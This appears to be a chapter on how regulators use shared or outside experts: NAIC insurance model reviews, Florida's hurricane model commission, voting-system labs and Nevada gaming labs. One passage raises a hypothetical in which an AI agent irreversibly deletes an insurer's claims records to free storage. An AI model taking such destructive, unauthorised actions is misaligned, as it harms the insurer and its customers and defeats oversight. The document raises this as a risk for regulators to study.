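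The agreement protects insurers' secrets. The NAIC may share a state's filing material only with the state's permission, and it must use its best efforts to resist outside demands for it. The reports are for regulators only. This confidentiality makes it easier for states to share, but it also means that outsiders can't check the quality of the reports or see how often a report changed a state's decision. Unlike Boeing's authorized representatives, the reviewers don't work for the companies whose products they assess.

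### How the NAIC rations its specialists

Under the draft manual, the team concentrates on the 20 largest insurance groups and on vendors that are licensed or operate in at least 10 states. It can make exceptions, such as for a smaller company with an innovative method. Each state may request first reviews of at most two models per calendar month, and states with fewer requests in the previous six months get priority. The team also keeps at least four places a month for states with short legal deadlines.

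These rules make sense for a small team. One report on a large insurer's model can help dozens of states, and a limit per state stops a few busy departments from filling the queue. Small insurers that buy their models from a national vendor are partly covered. The rules don't cover small insurers that build their own models and sell in a few states whose departments have no actuaries. Those departments need the most help, but they would have to argue for an exception to get it.

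The quarterly capacity review also has a weakness, because if the team can't meet the states' needs, the task force that oversees it must look for efficiencies or suggest other resources before its chair discusses adding NAIC staff with a higher committee. Pooling reduces the total number of experts the states need, but someone still has to pay for enough of them.

### What the team may not do

The NAIC has no power to regulate insurers, and the manual rules out four actions for its reviewers. They may not:

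- take on any regulatory authority,
- write the objections that go to the company,
- recommend accepting or rejecting a model or any variable in it, or
- carry out separate analysis of whether a model correlates with unlawful characteristics or has a disparate impact.

These limits keep responsibility with the state. The NAIC provides its reports "as is", without a warranty, and a state that wants to use one in a hearing must pay the NAIC's costs of helping. A department can't justify rejecting a rate by saying that the NAIC rejected it, so it needs at least one official who understands the report well enough to explain it to a judge or an insurer.

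The last restriction leaves some of the hardest work to the states. Disparate impact means that a rule affects a protected group more heavily even though it doesn't mention that group. Suppose the young-driver model also used a credit score that was lower on average in one ethnic group. The score might predict claims, or it might partly stand in for ethnicity. To find out, an analyst would need data or estimates about customers' ethnicity and a test of how prices change when the score is removed. A department that needed the NAIC to review a GLM is unlikely to be able to do this alone.

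There is a reasonable case for the restriction, because states forbid different kinds of discrimination and a shared team that ran the discrimination test would soon face pressure to say what result was acceptable. But the team could still run an agreed calculation and let each state interpret the result, as it does for the rest of the model. The restriction therefore seems to be as much a political choice as a technical one.

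### The white paper and the lists of questions

The white paper *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* gave the reviewers a common method. The NAIC's actuarial task force adopted it in September 2020, and the full membership did so in April 2021. It covers generalized linear models (GLMs), which many regulators already knew, for personal car and home insurance.

It advises regulators to check that the rating factors meet the legal standard, understand the data and the model thoroughly, evaluate how the model improves the insurer's pricing, and allow competition and innovation, which includes finishing reviews in a reasonable time.

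An appendix turns this into specific requests, each with a level of importance. Level 1 covers what a reviewer needs to start, such as the sources of the data. Level 2 goes deeper. For example, a model built on national data may not suit a particular state, so a reviewer should check that hurricane losses affect prices only where hurricanes can occur. Levels 3 and 4 are for models that have raised concerns. At Level 4, a reviewer might ask the insurer to reconcile its totals with outside insurance reports.

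This kind of document helps a generalist more than a textbook would because it explains what a worrying answer looks like. The task force estimated that insurers should already have more than half of the information on file. Regulators also intended the guidance for training new staff, especially those who don't take part in NAIC discussions, and the NAIC runs training sessions on predictive models. The guidance and training can teach someone how to question a GLM, although building one takes more skill.

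Reviewers need to ask different questions about newer models. In the young-driver GLM, a reviewer can read off the effect of age as one number, but in a model made of many decision trees, that effect may differ for every combination of car, address and mileage. Some familiar statistics, like the p-values that measure significance, may not exist either. The task force has added appendices for other types of model over the years, but in the 2025 draft, the checklist that states use to collect evidence still covered only GLMs.

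Some models are specialised enough that a state may want a separate body of experts. Florida has one for hurricane models.

### Does shared guidance become regulation?

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objects that guidance like this can become regulation that no legislature passed. A state legislature sets a broad standard for rates, and an unelected national association then agrees on a long list of things to check. If departments expect every item on the list, an insurer must supply them all or wait longer for its rates, even though no statute mentions them.

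The regulators reply that the white paper doesn't create standards and could not change the law. States keep their authority, can adapt the guidance, and need not ask for every item. The agreement for model reviews similarly states that it transfers no regulatory power to the NAIC.

This reply is right about the law, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The white paper suggests that insurers who want quick decisions may wish to supply Level 2 information at the start. The 2025 draft encourages states to update their filing requirements whenever the task force adopts new guidance, and states that do so can make an optional question mandatory without a vote in any legislature.

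How much this matters depends on what the guidance asks for. A request for standard errors gives a department the evidence it needs to apply a standard that legislators passed, and few legislators would want to debate standard errors. Insurers also benefit if 50 departments ask similar questions. Guidance that in effect banned a type of model would be much harder to defend, because elected officials should decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. The NAIC's ban on recommending acceptance or rejection helps keep its staff from making that choice.

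### From pricing models to AI

Insurers now use AI to handle claims, detect fraud and answer customers, as well as to set prices. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, which each state's regulator can issue to insurers. The bulletin explains how existing insurance law applies to AI. Under it, regulators expect insurers to maintain a written programme for governing their AI systems. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the bulletin, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

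A written programme is easy to produce, so regulators needed a way to examine what companies actually do. The NAIC drafted a set of questionnaires, at first called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups criticised the questionnaires heavily before trials began. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the NAIC has since renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to reduce confusion about its purpose, and that it is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

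The supplement has four parts. Exhibit A asks an insurer how many AI systems it uses in each area of its business, and how many of its models directly affect consumers or have a material financial effect. A regulator who finds little risk there can stop. Otherwise, the regulator can move on to the other three exhibits, which cover the company's governance, its high-risk models and the data those models use.

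Twelve states, including California, Florida and Connecticut, began piloting the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool in March 2026. Some added its questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them separately. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warned companies that taking part could be mandatory in some states. Officials from the pilot states met almost weekly to compare experiences, according to the August minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

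The pilot led to better questions. According to a summary of changes to NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, the next version explicitly asked for a list of a company's models and added a question about how the company makes their decisions explainable. It also counted GLMs separately from generative AI and from "agentic" systems, which can take actions themselves, so regulators could distinguish an insurer with 30 ordinary pricing formulas from one with 30 AI agents. Regulators planned two rounds of public comment and aimed to adopt a final version at their November 2026 meeting in Dallas.

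The supplement still depends heavily on what companies report. A regulator can set the threshold for a "material" effect or accept the company's own, provided the company explains it. Accepting the company's threshold makes the work easier for a department with few specialists, but it lets the insurer influence which models the department sees. The California DMV has the same difficulty with summaries of safety cases.

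Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, advised the working group on judging insurers' answers. The reply Imsirovic hears most consistently from insurers is that a human is "in the loop". Imsirovic suggested asking for an example in which a person had challenged the system's result, changed it or stopped the process. Monitoring also proves little if it never leads the company to change anything. A generalist can ask about both without knowing how the model works.

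Other risks take more technical knowledge to understand. Imsirovic described tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which AI models performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when they had ten times the computing budget, without any retraining. An insurer that gives more time, tools or permissions to a model its staff have already approved could therefore change the risk. Nevada's Gennady Stolyarov raised the possibility that an AI agent might irreversibly delete an insurer's claims records to free storage space. Meetings like this let officials from small departments hear about such problems before they occur at a company in their own state.

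Many insurers buy the same model or data from the same vendor, so one vendor's mistake can affect many companies. The insurer may not know how the model works, and the vendor may have no direct duty to the state. In March 2026, an NAIC working group discussed revisions to its proposed rules for these vendors, which include a registry, as Silverstein reported for Foley & Lardner. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the registry would not work as a licence, and insurers would still have to check their vendors themselves. Regulators could at least use it to find out whom to call when the same unusual result appears in several states.

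Individual states can move ahead of the NAIC. In November 2026 California asked insurers how they use AI and planned a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). Connecticut has proposed that insurers keep testing the AI they use to handle claims and decide whom to insure, and that they have ways to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026). Someone will have to judge whether such tests are adequate. The NAIC's specialists do this for pricing models, but their review service was built for rate filings, which don't include claims systems.

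## How does Florida's expert panel check hurricane models?

Florida inspects hurricane models much more closely than the NAIC's shared team inspects pricing formulas. Since 1995, an expert panel called the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has decided which models home insurers may use to justify their prices. The panel sends specialists to the companies that build the models to question the developers, read the code and watch the software run.

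### What a hurricane loss model computes

An insurer can price car accidents from its own claims, because accidents happen every day. A major hurricane may not hit a given town for generations, so modellers simulate storms instead. The Commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) describes a typical model as four parts that run in sequence:

1. The first part generates thousands of imaginary hurricanes, whose tracks and strengths follow patterns in the historical record.
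2. The second calculates the wind that each storm produces at each location.
3. The third estimates how much damage that wind does to a building.
4. The last turns the damage into a cost for the insurer.

Suppose a model simulates 10,000 years for a house with $300,000 of cover. (The numbers are invented.)

| Worst storm of the year at the house | Years out of 10,000 | Loss each time | Total loss |
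|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging | 400 | 2%, or $6,000 | $2.4 million |
| Severe | 100 | 15%, or $45,000 | $4.5 million |
| Catastrophic | 20 | 60%, or $180,000 | $3.6 million |

The losses add up to $10.5 million, or an average of $1,050 a year. Modellers call this average the loss cost, and the insurer adds its expenses and profit to it. The model can also add up the claims from all of an insurer's houses in each simulated year. The total that only one year in a hundred exceeds is the 100-year "probable maximum loss", which the insurer uses to help decide how much money it needs in reserve.

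The 20 catastrophic years account for a third of the loss cost. If a rival model produced 30 of them, the loss cost would rise by 17%, to $1,230. Historical records can hardly show which model is right. If a catastrophic storm hits the house once in 500 years on average, as in the first model, there is a 78% chance of seeing none in 125 years of records. At the rival model's rate of once in 333 years, the chance is still 69%. Modellers get more data by counting storms along a longer stretch of coast, but then they have to judge how similar those places are.

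### Why the models became a problem for regulators

Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami in August 1992 and cost insurers about $15 billion. Several Florida insurers failed. Many companies had based their prices on a few decades of claims that included no storm like it, so they had charged far too little. After Andrew, they turned to simulation models sold by private firms. Premiums calculated from these models were often much higher.

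The state's Department of Insurance then had to decide whether those premiums were excessive. Actuaries disagreed about the models, and the firms that built them did not want to explain them in public, where competitors could hear. The legislature created the Commission in 1995, partly "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals". One way a model could reach the new panel was by referral after the Department rejected it.

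### Twelve seats and a binding answer

The law, set out in the Florida Statutes' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*, reserves each seat for a particular office or profession:

| Members | Who chooses them |
|---|---|
| The state's insurance consumer advocate, its emergency management director, the head of Citizens (the state-backed home insurer), and the chief operating officer and an advisory actuary of the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund | They sit because of the posts they hold |
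| An actuary who handles property rates at the Office of Insurance Regulation | The Office's director |
| An actuary from a large home insurer, and four state university experts in insurance finance, statistics, computer system design and hurricane meteorology | The state's elected Chief Financial Officer (CFO) |
| A structural engineer from a state university | The governor |

The legislature added the engineer's seat to the panel in 2013. Members receive travel expenses but no pay, and nobody can sue them for what they do in the role.

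The Commission is housed in the State Board of Administration. The Board also runs the Catastrophe Fund, which reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses. The Board picks the Commission's chair each year and approves its budget, but has no authority over its findings. That independence matters because the fund must use those findings, as far as feasible, to set the premiums it charges insurers.

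Insurers must also use the methods and models that the Commission finds accurate or reliable, without adjusting them. Otherwise an insurer could raise an accepted model's results by a fifth. The Office of Insurance Regulation still decides whether the final rate is lawful.

Because the Office makes that final decision, the legislature exempted the Commission's standards from the state's normal rule-making procedure. Legislators chose this arrangement openly, and the Commission adopts its standards in public by roll-call vote. The R Street Institute's objection to the NAIC's guidance, that it could become regulation without a legislature's vote, therefore seems no stronger here, even though Florida insurers have to obey the findings.

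The Commission adopted its first standards for computer models in June 1996. It revised them every year until 2009, when the legislature switched revisions to odd-numbered years. The 2025 edition has 38 standards in six groups, which cover general matters, meteorology, statistics, buildings' vulnerability to wind, actuarial calculations and software.

The Commission takes much longer to write standards for a new subject than to revise existing ones. The legislature added home flood insurance to the Commission's work in 2014, and the Commission did not adopt its first flood standards until June 2017, even though its members already knew how to judge a catastrophe model.

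### Following one model through review

Impact Forecasting, a model developer owned by the insurance broker Aon, submitted version 3.0 of its Florida hurricane model in November 2024. A submission must explain how the model meets every standard, and qualified people at the company must certify that it meets each group of standards. The Commission posts the final submission on its website.

The Commission met on January 3, 2025 to look for "deficiencies", which are gaps or errors in the required documents. It found one in Impact Forecasting's submission, where a table of yearly hurricane rates had empty cells. The company filled them in on time. A company that misses its deadline drops out and must wait for the next round.

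The members also list "issues", which are doubts about whether the model itself is sound. They can't require a single company to submit extra public documents to settle an issue, because that could expose more of its work than its rivals have to show, so the company answers during the audit instead.

The auditors belong to the Professional Team, a group of outside specialists under contract to the State Board of Administration. In 2025 the team had 11 members, with at least two in each of its five fields: meteorology, statistics, structural engineering, actuarial science and computer science. Before visiting a company, they send it a letter of questions. In their letter to Impact Forecasting, they asked how changes to the storm and wind parts of the model had moved loss costs by up to 30% in several counties.

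Five team members, one from each field, visited the company from April 22 to 25 and met 19 of its staff and consultants. According to the Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025), the new version of the model raised average loss costs across Florida by 20.1%. The storm and wind parts accounted for 12.7% and the damage part for 6.3%. The team traced higher losses in the Panhandle and lower ones in the north-east to the new set of simulated storms. It also compared the model's results with past insurance claims.

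The team checked whether any part of the model had been adjusted to hide a mistake in another. If the simulated winds were too strong and the simulated houses too sturdy, the two mistakes could cancel out and the totals would match past claims, but the model would still misprice a town with a different mix of houses. Only someone who can examine the parts separately would notice. The team found no sign of such adjustments.

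Auditors can also order tests and watch the model run, so that the company can't tune it beforehand to give convenient answers. The 2025 standards add a "code dive", in which the company takes the auditors from a feature's description to its code and tests. FAA reviewers follow a requirement through a supplier's records in much the same way.

The team reports whether the model meets each standard, but it may not tell the company how to fix a problem. If the company can't fix it during the visit, it can request a second one. If it thinks the team is wrong, it can argue its case to the Commission.

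### The trade-secret session and the vote

Under Florida's open-meetings law, the Commission could discuss a model's inner workings only in front of the company's competitors, so for years its members relied on the Professional Team to examine the trade secrets for them. In 2005 the legislature let the Commission close the part of a meeting that deals with trade secrets. In 2010 it required a recording of the whole closed part, and the recording stays confidential.

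The company presents the material in a closed session. Under the current rules, it hands out 18 numbered copies and collects them, along with everyone's notes, before anyone leaves the room. It may show only what the Professional Team has already seen on site. If the material differs significantly from what the team saw, the Commission suspends its review until the team has examined it. Commission members may not vote or discuss other business in the session.

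In the public part that follows, the company explains how its model meets each standard, and the Professional Team comments. Members then vote by roll call on each group of standards, and any member can ask for a separate vote on a single standard. A model must win a majority on every standard. Impact Forecasting's model passed on June 13, about seven months after the company submitted it.

Outsiders can't check the secret parts, but they can read the submission and the audit report, watch the vote and see who took part. The NAIC's model reviews, by comparison, are for regulators only.

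The Commission also has a procedure for mistakes found after it has accepted a model. A company that finds a difference between the accepted model and the one its clients use must report it without delay. The most serious class of differences includes any that changes the loss cost of a single ZIP code by more than 1%. In February 2015, after Applied Research Associates reported an error, the Commission suspended its acceptance of the company's model. It accepted a corrected version two months later. Still, the procedure depends on the company finding and reporting the mistake.

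### The public model

One of the models the Commission reviews, the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, comes from a team led by Florida International University that includes researchers from other universities and a federal weather laboratory. The Office of Insurance Regulation paid for its development and uses it to check insurers' filings. The Commission has accepted it under every set of standards since 2006.

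A public model gives the state an estimate from a group that doesn't depend on insurers for its sales. If an insurer's chosen model produces a loss cost of $1,500 for a type of house and the public model produces $1,000, the Office has a reason to ask why. It can't assume the public figure is right, because public researchers can make mistakes too. Work on the public model also trains students in a field with few experts, and some of those students may later work for regulators.

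The public model goes through the same audit. The Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on its May visit lists four deficiencies, mostly missing explanations, which the university team had corrected. The model's updates raised loss costs by only 0.8%. A newer storm record raised them by 4.2%, but treating more old houses as renovated lowered them by 3.5%.

The auditors asked why some of the data were so old. The university's model used repair costs from 2008, and the researchers had not checked its predictions of damage to interiors and utilities against any storm after 2004. Impact Forecasting had recalibrated its model with claims from five hurricanes between 2016 and 2022. The auditors accepted the university's explanations, but a benchmark is less useful if its data are older than those behind the models it is supposed to check. A state that wants a public model therefore has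 to keep paying for new data after it has funded the original research.

There is also a small conflict of interest, because the Office's actuary votes on whether to accept the model that the Office funds. The audit and the public vote limit the risk.

### The first standards on AI

At its January 2025 meeting the Commission raised modellers' use of AI as an issue, and the Professional Team asked about it during that spring's audits. On October 28 the Commission adopted two standards on AI. The first covers AI inside the hurricane model and requires the company to document its policy, the types of AI it uses, the data and training behind them, and how it measures whether they work. The second covers AI used to help write the software and requires the company to set out which uses it allows, how it catches wrong output, how it reports incidents, and who is responsible.

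These are mostly record-keeping duties, and neither standard sets a minimum accuracy for AI components. On their own, they could become mere paperwork. But the Professional Team will examine the records on site, and companies that use closed sessions must present part of this material in them.

The older standards also apply to the results, however the company produced them. Every modeller must run the same imaginary houses through its model. One is a 1980 wooden house with a weakly attached roof and unprotected windows. Another is a 2007 house with protected windows and metal straps that hold the roof to the walls. If the stronger house had the higher loss cost, a reviewer would see that something was wrong without knowing how the AI worked. Tests like this can't catch every error, but they suit a technology whose workings are hard to understand.

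The first reviews under the new standards are due in 2027.

### Can models that disagree all be accurate?

The Commission accepted six hurricane models in June 2025. It reviews each one independently, and nothing in its procedure requires them to agree. It defines an "accurate" model as one that meets the standards, because no model of rare storms can match known facts exactly. On the same day in June, it accepted Impact Forecasting's model, whose loss costs had just risen by 20.1%, and the public model, whose loss costs had risen by 0.8%. A model's estimates can therefore change by a fifth between reviews and the Commission can still accept it. The two increases don't show how far apart the models are, because they may have started from different levels.

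Critics can reasonably say that this lets an insurer choose the model that best supports the price it wants. But for the house with 20 or 30 catastrophic years, both assumptions fit the record, so if the Commission forced the models to agree, it would hide the uncertainty and might make them all wrong together. Comparing the models is a better safeguard. Each submission gives loss costs by ZIP code, and every modeller runs the same set of insured properties, so the Office of Insurance Regulation can see when an insurer has picked the highest of the six.

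The sharpest dispute has been over how often hurricanes will strike in the next few years. In 2006 Risk Management Solutions, whose model now belongs to Moody's, began recommending a five-year forecast instead of the long-run average. This raised its loss estimates for Florida and the Gulf Coast by about 40%. Supporters argued that Atlantic hurricanes had become more frequent, so prices based on a century of storms would be too low. Opponents replied that nobody could forecast five years of hurricanes well enough, and that the change conveniently favoured higher premiums. For Florida rate filings, the Commission still accepted only model versions based on the long-run record.

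No hurricane then made landfall in Florida from late 2005 until September 2016, but this is weaker evidence for the long-run average than it seems. Florida has averaged about two hurricane landfalls every three years. At that rate, the chance of none in the five years from 2006 to 2010 was about 4%. At a rate a quarter higher, it would have been about 1.5%. The quiet years were therefore unlikely on both sides' estimates, though more so on the forecasters'. The Commission's caution was still sensible, because homeowners would have paid more based on a method with no track record.

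Under the Commission's 2025 standards, a modeller may correct the historical storm record for climate change, but must justify the correction with current scientific literature and describe its effect on the number of Florida landfalls.

A simpler complaint is that the review is expensive. The public model's submission ran to more than 580 pages, and Impact Forecasting's staff spent four days with the auditors after months of preparation. A small firm might not be able to afford this every two years. The Commission is supposed to weigh such costs under its principles, and for an established model the audit concentrates on what has changed. New firms have also entered. Karen Clark & Company first won acceptance under the 2017 standards and Impact Forecasting under the 2019 standards. It is harder to know whether the cost kept other firms from trying.

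### When the expert seats are empty

The most serious weakness is how the panel gets its members. The five members the CFO appoints lose their seats when that CFO's term ends. The law doesn't let them stay until a successor arrives and sets no deadline for replacing them.

In 2011, the Commission cancelled its January 21 meeting because a newly elected CFO had not yet made the five appointments, according to the law firm Colodny Fass's notice *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Meeting Canceled* (2011). The next meeting on the Commission's list of transcribed meetings was in June.

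It happened again in 2025, when the CFO, Jimmy Patronis, resigned to run for Congress. The Florida Channel's *6/11/25 Capitol Update Extended* (2025) reported that by June the state had been without a CFO for several months and the Commission had lost five members. Florida had a new CFO by the summer, but a Commission member list from August 2026 still shows all five of those seats vacant.

Reviews continued because the Commission needs seven of its twelve members to hold a vote, and exactly seven seats were filled. Members could take part by phone or video, which helped, but a single absence would have stopped a vote, and four members could accept a model. The Professional Team kept its full range of experts because the Board's staff hire them by contract and their posts don't depend on the CFO. The Commission accepted six models in June 2025 and adopted its new standards in October.

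The arrangement was weaker than it looked from outside. The remaining members included actuaries and a structural engineer, but the seats for meteorology, statistics and computer science were empty. The panel adopted its first AI standards without its computer expert. The Professional Team helps draft the standards and could supply the missing knowledge, but no panel member could then tell when the team had missed something. A panel in that position has to trust its advisers, much as the weaker agencies in earlier chapters trusted firms, although these advisers don't work for the modellers.

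The problem could return in January 2027, when the Commission plans to review the next round of submissions and the CFO elected in November 2026 begins a new term. Anyone appointed before then would need reappointment. Florida could prevent this by letting members serve until their successors take over, or by staggering their terms so that the five seats don't all become vacant at once.

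## When can outside laboratories and auditors stand in for an agency's own experts?

Florida picks the specialists who inspect its hurricane models. Many regulators instead require a product's maker to get a certificate from a third-party laboratory. This arrangement appeals to agencies with few engineers, because a laboratory can spread the cost of staff and equipment over many customers and can usually hire faster than a government.

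But a laboratory isn't competent or independent just because it is neither the maker nor the regulator. Suppose a state requires slot machines to return at least 75 cents of every dollar to players in the long run. Whether officials can trust a certificate depends on the answers to five questions:

- Who writes the test? A thousand plays would show very little, because one jackpot could swing the average, while calculating the odds from the software would show a lot. A maker that proposes its own test can pick the easier one.
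- Who accredits the tester? Someone has to confirm that the laboratory employs people who can calculate odds, and that they do the work they describe.
- Who chooses and pays? A laboratory that fails many machines may lose customers to one that fails few.
- Who sees the results? If only the maker learns of a failure, it can try another laboratory and send the state only the pass.
- Who can check? Repeating the test on a few certified machines would expose a careless laboratory, but somebody must be able to repeat it.

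### Voting machines before federal testing

The National Association of State Election Directors used to accredit the laboratories that tested American voting machines. It relied on volunteers and received no federal money, according to Roll Call's *The Facts About Voting System Test Labs* (2007) and the Election Assistance Commission's *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab*. The digital-rights group EFF complained that the machines' makers paid for the reviews, which were largely closed to the public. Even so, 39 states required the association's certification, according to Route Fifty's *First labs get federal OK to certify voting equipment* (2007).

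In 2002 Congress passed the Help America Vote Act, which created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a small federal agency under four commissioners. The EAC had to write guidelines for voting systems and set up a programme in which accredited laboratories would test the systems, according to its *Testimony before the U.S. House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* (2007). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal government's measurement and standards agency, would evaluate the laboratories and recommend those that qualified, and the EAC would decide which to accredit. States did not have to take part unless their own laws required it.

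Congress funded new voting machines before the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) was certifying them. Election officials received $3.65 billion in the years right after 2002 and spent much of it on new machines, according to the EAC's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026). The EAC adopted its first Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) in 2005 and did not certify a system to them until just over three years later. After their first purchases, officials mostly waited until 2014 to buy again. So most of the machines that Congress paid for had, at best, passed only the older, volunteer-run testing scheme.

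### The laboratory that lacked its own tests

Hancock (2007), who ran the EAC's testing programme, explained in *Testimony Before the U.S. Election Assistance Commission* that NIST had warned the EAC that NIST's list of laboratories was very unlikely to be ready in time. The EAC therefore set up an interim scheme and had its own assessor examine three laboratories that the state directors' association had already accredited. SysTest and Wyle passed in August 2006, but CIBER, the largest tester of voting software, did not.

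In September 2006 the EAC told CIBER to develop standardised tests and stop relying on test plans suggested by voting-machine makers, according to a memo from the EAC's executive director to the commissioners (Wilkey, 2007, *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application*). CIBER also had to start checking that its staff carried out every required test. CIBER was the largest tester in the field, and it had apparently let the companies that paid it help decide how it tested their products.

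When the assessor returned in December, CIBER had new policies but had not fixed everything. CIBER's written reply in January marked several items "TBD". It sent more documents in February, and the EAC was still reviewing them in May when Wyle announced that it had hired two former CIBER employees. The EAC asked CIBER about the change. In June, the EAC ended the application and its chair, Davidson (2007), informed the state election directors.

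This episode is good evidence for keeping some expertise. The volunteers who had accredited CIBER either missed the problem or accepted it, but a competent assessor found it within about two months of the programme's launch.

The EAC handled the publicity badly by not telling the public about CIBER's failings before the November 2006 election. Warren Stewart of VoteTrustUSA called for a federally funded testing authority, according to InternetNews' *Feds Failed to Warn on Flawed E-Vote Lab*. An EAC spokeswoman replied that CIBER's failure to win accreditation proved the oversight was working. That was a fair defence of the assessment, but election officials who already owned machines tested by CIBER still needed to know that the tests might have been poor.

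NIST's permanent scheme was more thorough. Its assessors applied ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and a NIST handbook for voting systems. They spent four days at CIBER in December 2007. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC) itself reviewed matters that don't require engineers, such as conflict-of-interest policies, finances and whether the laboratory kept its records for five years. The first five laboratories waited between 11 and 21 months for NIST's recommendation, according to the EAC's *Voting System Testing Laboratories That Have Applied to NVLAP*. CIBER got its recommendation in June 2008 and later became one of five accredited laboratories, according to Government Technology's *CIBER Granted Voting System Testing Accreditation*.

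Having NIST evaluate laboratories seems sensible for a small agency like the EAC, because NIST already knew how to do it and the EAC did not have to learn. But accreditation covers a company's procedures, and the people who make those procedures work can leave for a competitor, as CIBER's did.

### Certification in 2026, and a standard from 2005

To get a certificate today, a maker applies to the EAC and then writes a test plan with an accredited laboratory. The EAC must approve the plan before testing begins, which addresses the main fault it found at CIBER. The laboratory then tests the system against about 1,200 requirements, which can mean 6,000 to 8,000 tests. If a requirement is ambiguous, the laboratory or the maker can ask the EAC for a ruling. EAC staff review the laboratory's final report and keep a copy of the approved software with a digital fingerprint, so officials can check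 whether a machine runs the same version.

Voting machine makers still choose the laboratory that tests their system and pay it, typically about $1 million for a new system. In 2007 the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) had no power to collect money from makers, so it could not have charged them and hired the laboratories itself.

The laboratories can only test against the standard they receive, and the EAC has been slow to replace it:

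| Guidelines | Adopted | First system certified |
|---|---|---|
| VVSG 1.0 | 2005 | Just over three years later |
| VVSG 1.1 | 2015 | None, because no maker submitted one |
| VVSG 2.0 | February 2021 | July 2025 |

Part of the delay was political. The EAC lacked a quorum of commissioners from late 2010 until early 2015, so it could not adopt new guidelines. Florida's hurricane panel has the same weakness when its seats are empty.

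No laboratory was accredited to test against VVSG 2.0 until 22 months after the EAC adopted it. The first application to certify a voting system came two months later, and testing and review took another 29 months. The EAC certified Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard in July 2025 and a Smartmatic system that November. By May 2026, five makers, including Hart, had other systems in testing or had applied. The ES&S systems that election officials now use are still certified under the 2005 guidelines, according to ES&S's *VVSG FAQ*. Nearly all the federally certified machines in the November 2026 elections therefore met a two-decade-old standard, and even a perfectly honest laboratory would have passed them.

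States add their own checks, which vary widely. In Texas a panel of examiners inspects each system and questions the maker, and the secretary of state has never overruled the panel. Most of the state and local officials the Election Assistance Commission interviewed knew only vaguely what VVSG 2.0 requires. They rely on the certificate, so the competence of the few people responsible for it matters a great deal.

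### Nevada builds its own laboratory

Nevada's Gaming Control Board, which the legislature created in 1955, learned to test electronic gaming machines itself. Its engineers could turn a vague standard into a precise one. In 1989 Ed Allen, who headed the Board's electronic services division, testified about slot machines from the company Universal. He argued that a sophisticated player should be able to estimate the odds by counting the winning symbols, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. The Nevada Gaming Commission, which makes the final decisions, voted 4 to 1 that the machines were too misleading.

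A state laboratory can fail too. Ron Harris, who worked in Nevada's laboratory, secretly wrote a program for the laptops that state agents used to check slot machines in casinos. When an agent connected to a machine, the program changed it so that a particular sequence of coins would produce a jackpot, so the inspections spread the fraud, according to Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*. The laboratory's head, Rex Carlson, received credit for uncovering it, according to Las Vegas Sun's *Ex-Control Board lab boss open up file of Del Papa* (1999). Catching Harris required a colleague who also understood the software.

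In 2004 the Nevada Gaming Control Board finished a laboratory for systems that let people gamble without cash and took back testing that outside agencies had been doing, according to its announcement, *Gaming Device Testing on Cashless Wagering Systems* (2004). Its technology division later grew to about 50 people and moved to a laboratory three times the size of the old one. Checking a new game took about a month, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slots testers spread out in new lab*.

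### Nevada hands over the testing

On July 1, 2012, Nevada moved pre-approval testing of casino games to private laboratories. The state wanted to avoid bottlenecks as technology changed faster, and private firms could adjust their staffing more easily. Velotta (2012) reported in *Nevada moving toward letting private labs test new casino games* that state engineers would instead set policy, certify the laboratories and study new technology. Gaming Laboratories International and BMM International were the first to register. Their staff check that a machine won't shock anyone, that its draws are random and that it handles money correctly, according to Vegas Inc's *Las Vegas gaming lab hiring, but only nongamblers*.

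The makers choose and pay the laboratory, as they do for voting machines. Mark Lipparelli, then the Board's chairman, said its staff would "watch the watchdog", and according to BMM, some of them became auditors of the laboratories.

In 2018 Nevada fined Gaming Laboratories International (GLI) for putting the state's reputation for controlling gambling at risk. GLI was supposed to test a system for analysing casino revenue independently, but it helped the developer improve the system and then certified it (Roedel, 2018). The company agreed to let regulators inspect it up to three times a year. One of its divisions, SLI Compliance, is among the laboratories that test voting machines for the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC).

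Nevada's own engineers still review the private laboratories' certificates and recommend whether to approve a product. They investigate players' complaints and inspect every licensed location at least once every three years. Under the Nevada Legislature's *2022 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2022), the Board may inspect any game on offer and charge makers and laboratories for the cost.

A 2009 case, from before the state outsourced its testing, shows why inspections after approval matter. Reason's *Bug in Video Poker Machine Leads to Federal Hacking Case* describes how two state engineers went to a Las Vegas casino to examine a video poker machine whose software contained a hidden error. The error dated from 2002, and laboratory tests and a code review had missed it. A second laboratory repeating the same tests would probably have missed it too.

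Fewer staff now do this work. Around 2019 the technology division had 26 people, including 14 engineers, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board. By February 2026 it had 18 people, including 6 engineers, and the state had almost 150,000 slot machines, according to the Board's *Informational Report* (2026). The division reviewed about 2,000 new or changed products a year at both dates, so the number per engineer rose from about 140 to roughly 330, although auditors and technicians share the work.

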